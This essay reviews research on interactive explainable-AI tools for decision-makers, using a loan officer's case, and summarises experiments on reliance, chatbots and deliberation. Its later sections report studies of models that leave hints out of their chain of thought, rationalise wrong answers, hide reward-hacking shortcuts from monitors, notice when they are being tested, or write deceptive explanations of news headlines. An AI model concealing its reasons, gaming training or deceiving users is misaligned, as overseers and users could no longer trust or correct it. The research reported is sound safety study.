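The plumber wants to know how much debt he has to repay, and may not care about halving it in particular. A what-if display can answer his question only by trial and error. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that can search for the answer because it accepts cases with missing values. In the paper's example, a decision tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 and the heater's setting is unknown, the tool works out that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

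Suppose the bank classes any risk above 0.60 as high. The officer could fix the plumber's income, let his debt vary and ask which debts would take him out of the high-risk class. Under the steady model, any debt up to 30,000 euros would, so the plumber has to repay 10,000. Under the model with a jump, only a debt up to 15,000 would, so he has to repay 25,000. Knowing how much to repay is far more useful to him than knowing what would happen at 20,000.

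Users of REASONX can also add background knowledge in the form of linear constraints. The plumber would presumably repay his debt out of his savings. If the bank's model also counted savings, the officer could require that

(old savings − new savings) = (old debt − new debt)

and the tool would consider only repayments he could make without finding new money. This deals with part of the trouble with the bakery's counterfactual, which added two years of rent payments and left everything else as it was. The answer to one query can also go into the next, so she can keep narrowing the question.

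REASONX works on decision trees. If the bank's model is something else, a tree has to imitate it, and State and colleagues stress that the answers are then only as good as the imitation. A tree can represent the jump at 15,000 euros exactly, with a single yes-or-no question, but can only approximate a steady rise with a series of steps. State and colleagues designed the interface for machine learning developers, so a loan officer would need a colleague's help or a simpler screen to use it.

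### Evidence for and against the officer's own view

All these tools start from the model's score, which Miller thinks is the wrong place to start. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than a hundred people chose Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

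Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation, which seems to consider an alternative, gives the user only the reasons against that alternative and none of the reasons for it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which doesn't necessarily recommend anything. The tool he sketches for diagnosing skin cancer starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma can select it and see that the bleeding, scarring, colour and position on the back count in favour, while the itching, asymmetric shape and recent change of colour count against. She can then do the same for melanoma.

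He supports this with a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an answer and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a tool should let the officer form a view and then help her challenge it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is usually defined as

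log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

which compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 30 per cent of borrowers who default owe more than 30,000 euros, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay. A debt of that size then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. A fact that is twice as common among borrowers who repay has a weight of about −0.7. The officer sees both, whichever way she is leaning. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same measure to images of skin lesions.

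With such a tool, the officer might propose lending to the plumber once he has repaid 20,000 euros. The tool would show her his low income as evidence against this, and his smaller debt as evidence for or against it, depending on the figures. If those figures come from past borrowers, the evidence describes people like the plumber, not how the bank's model would treat his application. That may be better for deciding whether to lend to him, but worse for telling him what his next score will be.

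Weighing evidence also takes more effort than reading a recommendation. Miller accepts that users may dislike it, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for fairly high-stakes decisions where people have time to explore their options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise expects some decision-makers to prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. An officer with two minutes for each file would probably prefer the recommendation.

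### What happens to an objection

Suppose the officer tells the tool that it is wrong about the baker because the gap in his rental record only means he lived with his parents. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) complains that most explainable AI makes no provision for such a correction. It compares these systems to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes.

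One proposal is to test whether communication works in both directions. If a person refutes a machine's explanation, or uses it to perform better, she understood it. Likewise, if a machine refutes what a person tells it, or uses it to perform better, the information was intelligible to the machine. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since someone can understand an explanation without disagreeing with it. Even so, the refutation test seems too generous, because people often reject things they have misunderstood.

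One example is a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A senior radiologist judged 13 of its 30 explanations incomplete or incorrect. He objected that one explanation left out a cloudy patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. He also rejected four explanations for predictions he thought were correct, so he was doing more than checking whether he agreed with the answer. But his objections had no effect on the model, which was fixed once its developers had built it.

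An older system called PEIRS did respond to objections. It helped pathologists interpret laboratory results by applying rules with exceptions. When a pathologist rejected the reasoning behind an interpretation, the rules changed so that the system wouldn't repeat the mistake. It was in routine use for about four years and accumulated around 2,000 rules. However, PEIRS had no way to disagree with the pathologist, so it worked only as long as the pathologist was right. Srinivasan and colleagues want a machine that either revises its view or shows the person why the objection fails. They also want it to ask questions, such as why the person classified a case a certain way.

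In this scheme, a person refutes an explanation by giving a counterexample. If the explanation is that a chest is clear because the X-ray has certain features, she can point to an X-ray with the same features from a patient who has a disease. Counterexamples are less suitable for lending. The officer may remember a customer who had a gap in his rental record and repaid every cent, but one customer doesn't refute the claim that such customers default more often. She would need to show that the gap means something different in the baker's case, and the model may have no input for that. The tool could at best record her reason and pass it to someone who can decide whether the bank should collect better information.

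A tool can at least acknowledge evidence against its own advice. Berman discusses two anaesthetists who disagree about whether to put a breathing tube through a patient's mouth or nose. The one who prefers the nose seems to concede that the patient's large airway favours the mouth. In the rewritten dialogue, the system recommends the nose but confirms, when asked, that the large airway is a reason to use the mouth. The officer could use the same kind of answer to find out whether the model had counted the baker's low debt in his favour.

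The table compares the four designs on the conditions that depend on the software.

| | Fixed chart | What-if display | Grounded assistant | Deliberative tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her own question | No | Only by changing inputs | Yes, within its grammar | Yes, about options she proposes |
| Follow up | No | By trying other values | Yes | Yes |
| Put a counter-consideration | No | Only as a change to an input | Only if the grammar covers it | Yes, if the tool has data on it |
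| See a revision or a record | No | The score changes with the inputs, but the model doesn't | Same as the what-if display | Only if the designers add it |
| Result for the halved debt | Same list for both models | 0.50 or 0.70 | 0.50 or 0.70, in a sentence | Evidence for and against lending at the lower debt |

Only the bank can provide a person who answers for the tool, so none of the designs does. If a bank printed a name and telephone number under a fixed chart and kept a file of officers' objections, its officers might be better able to dispute a score than officers at a bank with an excellent chatbot and nobody to call.

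### Whether a machine can be an interlocutor

Some philosophers would say that the officer isn't having a conversation with any of these tools. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) bases this view on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, when people talk to understand each other, they implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is appropriate under norms they share, and that they mean it. The listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker has to be ready to defend them.

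A language model produces sentences that look like such claims, but Monti argues that it can't vouch for them because it has no experience of the world to check its statements against, no place in a shared social life that would make its remarks appropriate or inappropriate, and no inner states to be sincere about. It also lacks self-reflection. It can change an answer when a user objects, but it can't question the rules it operates under. If its developers ban a word, it can't use the word, and it can't contest or revise the ban. Monti concludes that language models give impressive communicative performances without being communicative agents.

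He thinks better explanations would help, because giving them would treat the user as someone who is owed reasons. But the exchange still wouldn't be reciprocal. If the officer mentioned the baker's years with his parents and a chatbot replied that this was an excellent point which changed everything, the baker's score would still be 31 per cent, and the officer wouldn't have persuaded anyone.

This argument depends on a demanding theory of conversation, and one part of it applies less well to grounded assistants. Monti says that a language model's claims about the world are related only by probability to the texts it learned from. When TalkToModel reports a risk of 0.50, the number comes from running the credit model, and anyone with access can run it again. The number is therefore fairly well connected to the facts in question, but that connection doesn't make the assistant sincere or give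 it a stake in treating the plumber fairly.

The officer may not need the tool to have either. In Brand and Nannini's account, she is the interlocutor, and the tool only has to help her reason. People already get this kind of help from speakers who don't mean what they say. A member of a credit committee might argue against a loan she privately supports, so that her colleagues have to answer the objections. They can judge each objection for themselves, and it would be no worse if it came from a computer. Monti (2024) himself accepts in *AI Enters Public Discourse* that text from language models can support mutual understanding among people. He adds that the people who develop, use and spread these systems share responsibility for disclosing that an AI wrote the text and for checking its claims.

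This reply works for considerations that the officer can assess herself. If a tool suggests that a three-year gap in the baker's rental record might mean he lived with his parents, the tool's sincerity doesn't matter, because she can ring him and ask. The reply works less well for statements about the model, such as that the rental record added nine points to the score, which she has to take largely on trust. With a human colleague, she could rely on his honesty and his wish to keep his reputation. A tool has neither, so the bank needs somebody who has tested its statements and will answer for them if they are false.

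The baker needs more from a conversation than the officer does. When he objects to the refusal, he needs to talk to somebody he can persuade and who can change the decision. A tool that helped the officer see the force of his objection would be useful to him, but a chatbot that replaced her would need to be able to change the decision as well as agree with him.

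## Experiments comparing interactive and fixed explanations

A loan officer who can question an AI tool about its explanation might reason better than one who gets a fixed list of reasons, or she might just enjoy using the tool more. Several research groups have run experiments to test this, mostly with students and paid online participants rather than bank staff.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a bank gives half its officers a chart of feature attributions and the other half a chatbot that can also run the model on altered applications. If the chatbot group does better, the bank won't know whether asking questions helped or whether the what-if results would have helped just as much in a written report. A fair comparison gives both groups the same information and varies only how they get it.

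It is hard to give both groups the same information, because people with an interactive tool choose what they find out. One solution is to pair each officer who asks questions with another who reads a transcript of that conversation. Both would see the same words, so any remaining difference would come from the asking. None of the experiments below did this, though one came fairly close by using prewritten answers to the questions people usually ask.

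Researchers also need to measure more than satisfaction. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people each played a loan-approval game with either no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation or an interactive one. Trust averaged 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with the interactive one. However, each group had about four people, and these are only ratings. The model was also deliberately bad, and was right about 65 per cent of the time. People were more willing to accept it if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, but it is not clear that a bank should want people to accept such an inaccurate model.

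A better test of understanding asks people what the model does, preferably after the researchers have taken the tool away, so that nobody can just look up the answer. A test of reliance has to include cases where the system is wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measure appropriate reliance with two rates. Both count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right:

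AI reliance = (times the person switched to a correct AI answer) / (times the person started wrong and the AI was right)

self-reliance = (times the person kept a correct answer) / (times the person started right and the AI was wrong)

An officer who always follows the model's advice scores 100 per cent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never changes her mind scores the reverse. An explanation that helps officers tell good advice from bad should raise one rate without lowering the other.

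### Asking a chatbot or reading the answers

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger et al., 2026) reports the fairest of these comparisons. In the experiment, 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions, in fields such as marketing and healthcare, predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They had help from a readable model, with graphs of how each feature, such as temperature or wind speed, affected its predictions. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds.

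Everyone saw the same graphs. One group could also read a fixed set of questions and answers about how to interpret the graphs, based on what people had asked in earlier trials. The other group could type questions to a chatbot that had access to the model. Participants practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They then made new predictions without the chatbot or the written answers, and took a multiple-choice test.

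| | Fixed questions and answers | Chatbot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model works | 47% | 50% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 31% | 34% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 97.9 | 100.7 | 120.6 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Both groups predicted better than the model, but perhaps partly because they already knew that few people cycle in strong winds. Nobody worked without assistance, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped.

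Kruschel and colleagues seem too confident in expecting the result to hold in a much larger sample. Assuming the groups were about the same size, the chatbot group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the questions about how the model works, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.45 lower to 0.76 higher. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance, perhaps because they found the graphs clear enough and the chatbot had little to add.

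An older experiment was more favourable to interaction. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had 199 people use different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interactive explanations improved participants' scores on objective questions about the algorithm, but took longer to use and didn't change participants' trust in its decisions. The two results may be compatible, because participants in the older experiment could change an applicant's details and see what happened, while both groups in the bicycle experiment had graphs that already showed how the prediction changed with each feature. People may benefit from trying changes out directly, and benefit less from doing so through conversation.

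### A chatbot or a dashboard

Other researchers compare a chatbot with a dashboard, a set of screens that users click through. Most dashboards let people change inputs, so this comparison tests whether conversation is better than clicking. It can't show whether either is better than a fixed list.

Early results favoured conversational explanations. Most participants in Slack and colleagues' study preferred TalkToModel and did better with it, according to He and colleagues. Kruschel and colleagues cite that study and a 2024 study by Mindlin and colleagues as early evidence that such explanations improve understanding.

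He and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group got the advice alone. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and a what-if tool, and a third could get the same five from a chatbot by pressing buttons. A fourth group used the same chatbot, but it also drew attention to the features each participant had named as most important. The last group typed questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. This group was added later and was not in the preregistered plan.

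| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Chatbot using the person's criteria | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average minutes taken | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how many decisions they got right. But people with any of the explanation tools were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Participants who got only the advice kept their correct answers 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11 per cent for those with the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot group also kept correct answers significantly less often than the dashboard group. Each person's rate is based on very few cases, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, but a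 gap this large between groups of about 60 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The button chatbots and the dashboard showed no significant difference in understanding or trust, and the GPT-4 group did worse than all of them on the objective measure of understanding. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

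That measure is also flawed, because it captures agreement with the model as much as understanding of it. It compares the three features that mattered most to the participant's decision with the ones SHAP ranked highest for the model. A participant who understood that the model was relying on the loan amount, but thought it shouldn't, would get a low score. Yet an officer is supposed to weigh the model's reasons and sometimes reject them.

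The chatbot that used people's own criteria was a limited test of Miller's evaluative AI, and it did no better than the ordinary one. Miller could fairly object that participants still got a recommendation, which he wants to avoid. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, mention a 2023 study by Cabitza and others that tested something closer to his proposal. Giving physicians evidence for and against a decision did little to improve their diagnostic accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions.

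Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, took more care to keep the information equal. Their chatbot and dashboard used the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods, and every participant tried both. They excluded five of their ten participants, whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other cheating. The remaining five, who all had healthcare backgrounds, are too few for statistical conclusions, but some of their mistakes are informative.

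One question was which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five named the right feature with the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most across patients in general. The dashboard showed the general ranking and the patient's ranking side by side and didn't make clear which one applied, whereas the chatbot gave only the ranking for the patient they asked about. A printed page with only that ranking might have worked too, but its designer would have had to know what the reader would ask.

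The chatbot caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant said it was Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. A doctor who made this mistake would struggle to judge how reliable the predictions were, because knowing about Gemini would not help her assess the tree.

Participants typically rated the chatbot two points higher than the fixed explanations, on a five-point scale, for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system. They trusted the two equally. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a single tool that combined both.

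### Learning what a chart cannot tell you

The largest gains come from an experiment on a narrower problem. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees could usually read what a chart showed. When it didn't answer their question, they rarely noticed, and made up an answer from assumptions about how the chart worked. Several saw that a feature had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature. A feature attribution can't support that conclusion, as the example of the plumber's two credit models showed.

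More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues gave the interviewees a dashboard with three complementary explanations, and some thought the new charts confirmed what they already believed. Interviewees also often kept their original misreading when they used an ordinary chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation. One interviewee learned where to find the most important features but still preferred to infer them from a chart that didn't show them.

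The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the user's chart can answer her question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and gives her an explanation that can. They tested this with 316 people online. Some saw feature attributions, and others saw curves of how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. For each type of chart, one group got the chart with a brief note on what it showed, one had a chatbot that only pointed out the chart's limits, and one had the full chatbot.

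After studying two sample applicants, all participants lost access to the chatbot and answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four of the questions could be answered from the chart, and the correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart alone | Chatbot that states limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
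| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had heard a lot about the limits of charts seem to have learned to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Simply saying "cannot tell" more often would not explain their results, because they also did better on the answerable questions, where that response was wrong.

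It is less clear that they learned this by interacting. People who had only the chart received no warnings or complementary explanations, and they spent about 10 minutes on the study, compared with about 16 for the others. A printed note such as "a negative number here does not mean that raising this feature would help" might have produced part of the gain. The difference between the two chatbots can't be due to conversation, because both groups had one, but the full version did give people more to read.

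Still, a printed note would have to anticipate every misreading, and few people would finish it, whereas the chatbot could give just the warning that a question called for. It had many chances to do so, because 77.5 per cent of the questions participants typed couldn't be answered from the chart in front of them.

### Finding the faulty step

Language models often write out their working when they solve a problem, and readers can check it for mistakes. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of the working makes mistakes easier to find. In the study, 125 undergraduates read ten solutions to school mathematics problems and had to decide whether each was correct and, if it wasn't, which step was wrong.

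Some students read the working as ordinary text. The others could move through it step by step, as highlighted text, as code-like lines, or as a diagram with arrows connecting each quantity to the next. Students located the faulty step 66.1 per cent of the time with ordinary text, 79.3 per cent with highlighted text, 80.1 per cent with the code-like lines and 85.2 per cent with the diagram. The interactive groups were also a few seconds faster per problem on average, but these differences weren't significant.

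Participants' verdicts on whether the solutions were correct are less informative, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, while the group averages ranged from 73.5 to 85.6 per cent. It is much harder to find the faulty step by luck. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for verdicts, fault-finding and time taken, so at least some of those figures must be wrong. However, their separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text support the improvement in fault-finding.

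However, interaction may explain little of the improvement. The new formats also added a summary of the problem, gave each quantity its own colour and kept the question in view beside the working. A well-designed printed diagram could do all of that. Students could move forwards and back through the steps, but they couldn't ask why a step followed or tell the system that it had made a mistake, so it wasn't an interlocutor under the conditions for reasoning with a tool.

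The students could also check a doubtful step by doing the sum themselves, whereas a loan officer can't tell from the page whether the rental record really added nine points to the baker's score.

### Tools that argue and tools that ask

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes a system that discusses a decision with its user. In the experiment, 153 people who had once been admitted to a US graduate programme predicted whether other applicants would get in. One group worked alone. Another group made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with a fixed chart of how much each feature, such as an applicant's grades, contributed to it, and could then change their answer. In the deliberation group, participants first gave their own weight to each feature. The system then showed its weights beside theirs and prompted them to discuss the differences.

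The system could change its view during the discussion. A language model rated the strength of the participant's argument, S, from 0 to 1, and the system combined this with the AI's uncertainty, U, on the same scale:

new AI view = [(1 − U) × old AI view + S × participant's view] / (1 − U + S)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and a participant thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the AI's new estimate is (0.6 × 13 − 0.6 × 5) / 1.2, or 4 points. The system can criticise an objection in its reply, but its estimate can only stay the same or move towards the participant's. A well-phrased argument for a false conclusion would therefore move the estimate towards that conclusion. Some participants thought the AI gave in too easily, and one wondered whether he had really changed its mind or whether it was just programmed to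 respond that way.

The AI was right in only half the cases. Participants who deliberated with it got 59.8 per cent of decisions right, compared with 52.4 per cent for those with the fixed chart. The deliberation group accepted 47 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions, while the chart group accepted 65 per cent. The groups rejected correct suggestions at similar rates, 32 per cent with deliberation and 29 per cent with the chart. But the deliberation group did not do significantly better than people who had no AI, so the discussion may mainly have protected them from bad advice.

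When an AI is right half the time, almost anything that makes people rely on it less will seem to improve their decisions. If these rates stayed the same however accurate the AI was, deliberation would lead to better decisions than the chart until the AI was right about 86 per cent of the time. Above that, the extra correct suggestions people rejected would outnumber the extra wrong ones they caught. This estimate is rough, because the rates would probably change and the three-point difference in rejecting good advice could be due to chance.

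The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion. The deliberation group had to write down their own weights before seeing the AI's, could learn facts such as how an applicant's grades compared with everyone else's, and spent far longer on each case. Any of these might have helped without the discussion.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested a much simpler idea, turning explanations into questions. In a medical example from Fischer and colleagues, the system asks whether it follows from a headache that the patient has the flu, instead of stating that the patient has the flu because of a headache. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the research took place, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They were better at spotting flawed statements with the questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback, and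 they also became keener to check the information elsewhere.

A system can ask the question without listening to the answer, so a bank could print "Does a gap in the rental record mean that he missed payments?" under a fixed chart. If that made officers pause before refusing the baker, it would support their reasoning without any interaction. But loan decisions seldom depend on an obvious logical flaw, and somebody would have to choose which questions to print.

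### Better reasoning and better ratings

The table shows how the interactive or questioning version did against its comparison. A dash marks an outcome not covered above.

| | Comparison | Understanding | Error detection | Decision accuracy | Reliance | Trust or liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruschel and colleagues | Chatbot or fixed answers | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | – | – |
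| He and colleagues | Chatbots or dashboard | No clear difference; worse with GPT-4 | – | No clear difference | No better; worse self-reliance with GPT-4 | No clear difference in trust |
| Barbu and colleagues | Chatbot or dashboard | Better on one question (five people) | – | – | – | Easier to use; equal trust |
| Xuan and colleagues | Chatbot or chart alone | Better | Better at spotting unsupported conclusions | – | – | No clear difference in ease of understanding |
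| Zhou and colleagues | Interactive steps or plain text | – | Better | – | – | Preferred |
| *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* | Discussion or fixed chart | No clear difference in self-ratings | – | Better | Less over-reliance | Less trust |
| Danry and colleagues | Questions or statements | – | Better | – | – | – |

The last column and all of Sunny's results show whether people liked or trusted what they were using. Such ratings matter to a bank that wants its staff to use the tool, but they are poor evidence of reasoning. People can give lower ratings to a tool that helps them more, so a bank that chose its software by staff survey might reject it. People who deliberated with the admissions AI made better decisions than the chart group but trusted the AI less, rating their trust at 4.47 out of 7 compared with 5.52. In the credit card experiment, people who learned the limits of feature attributions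 understood them better than people who had only the chart did, but rated them as less detailed.

Finding a faulty step or recognising that a chart can't answer a question is better evidence, because nobody can do it reliably without thinking about the content. But Brand and Nannini want the officer to go further and decide whether a ground is a good one. Participants in the admissions experiment came closest to this. The AI added 11 points for applicants from the US and took 4 away from those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who deliberated with it noticed the bias. One asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. He had understood the model's ground and was disputing it, as an officer might dispute the use of a postcode. People with the fixed chart had no way to raise such an objection, so the two groups can't be compared on this.

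Participants spent a median of 236 seconds on each decision when they deliberated, compared with 33 seconds with the fixed chart and 23 seconds alone. An officer with twenty minutes for the bakery's file could easily fit the discussion in, but one with two minutes would have to stop about halfway through.

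## When a fluent explainer weakens the user's own judgement

A bank that can't spare four minutes of discussion for each decision could give its officers an assistant that writes a clear paragraph about every score. An officer can read the paragraph in twenty seconds, and it helps her if it is accurate and makes her think. But its purpose is to improve her judgement, so if it makes her judgement worse, it has negative value, however much she likes it. It might be wrong about what produced the score, or it might change her mind without giving her a good reason.

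### Whether a model's written reasoning is accurate

Some banks already use language models to draft loan memos, so the same model can make a recommendation and write the reasons for it. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Because this text comes before the answer, readers may be inclined to treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

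In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models mention in their chains of thought what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They identified the cases where a model had used the hint, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

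The equivalent in a loan file might be a colleague's note that reads "I don't like the look of this one". A model could follow the note but explain its recommendation with three paragraphs about the rental record. The officer would then carefully evaluate the rental record, unaware that she should be evaluating her colleague's hunch.

Anthropic also rewarded models for picking wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings they disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. For example, a model asked what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, might write at length about the dangers of fish.

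More training helped only a little. The researchers trained a version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting it to depend more on its written reasoning and so report its reasoning more accurately. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

These were artificial quizzes, and Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything down. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down its real reasons. The models are also old by now, but newer ones may need to write down less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to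 monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding measures how often the reasons these models write down are false, so we can't compare them with Anthropic's 25 per cent.

### How training can hide a shortcut

Developers can make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

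Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61 per cent drop probably came from the model writing less about each shortcut, or less about shortcuts it didn't take. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought its behaviour had improved a lot when it had got worse.

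This was one small run, and Google didn't use the resulting model in any product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty was responsible. Google cites the episode to help explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A bank could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its compliance staff give low ratings to explanations that mention an applicant's postcode, and the software company trains the assistant on these ratings. The assistant may stop mentioning postcodes while the recommendations still depend on them. The explanations would then look fairer, and officers would lose their best chance of noticing the problem.

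### Turning internal activity into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, one could instead look at what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing these numbers in English. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

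Robbins compared explanations of AI to translations from a language that nobody can read. Anthropic's method checks such a translation by translating it back. A vague or irrelevant description would fail this test, because the second copy of the model couldn't rebuild the original activations from it. But two translators could pass by using a private code that would mislead any other reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions, although they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

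In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the method's descriptions showed signs that Claude was treating the task as a test 16 per cent of the time. Its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular set of coding problems but under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users, so the method doesn't seem to find such signs everywhere.

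Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors that could read the descriptions identified the motivation only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, though auditors with other tools did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

Some of the descriptions are false. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. Researchers can catch an error like this by looking at the text, but they have no easy way to check a description of the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products are now based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Anthropic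 doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A bank's validation team might use such a method to investigate a model that behaved strangely, if the team had access to the model's activations. The method would help the loan officer much less, because she would get another well-written paragraph about the inside of a model with no better way to tell whether it was true.

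### Explanations that persuade

An inaccurate explanation does little harm if people can see that it is bad. Some of the researchers who had tried turning explanations into questions later tested whether people can do this. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to judge news headlines. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. Half of the participants saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other half also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

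The researchers had GPT-3 generate the reasons by completing both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for every headline, true or false. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Even if the tour had been real, it wouldn't have shown that anyone had announced the event, but the details make the claim sound researched.

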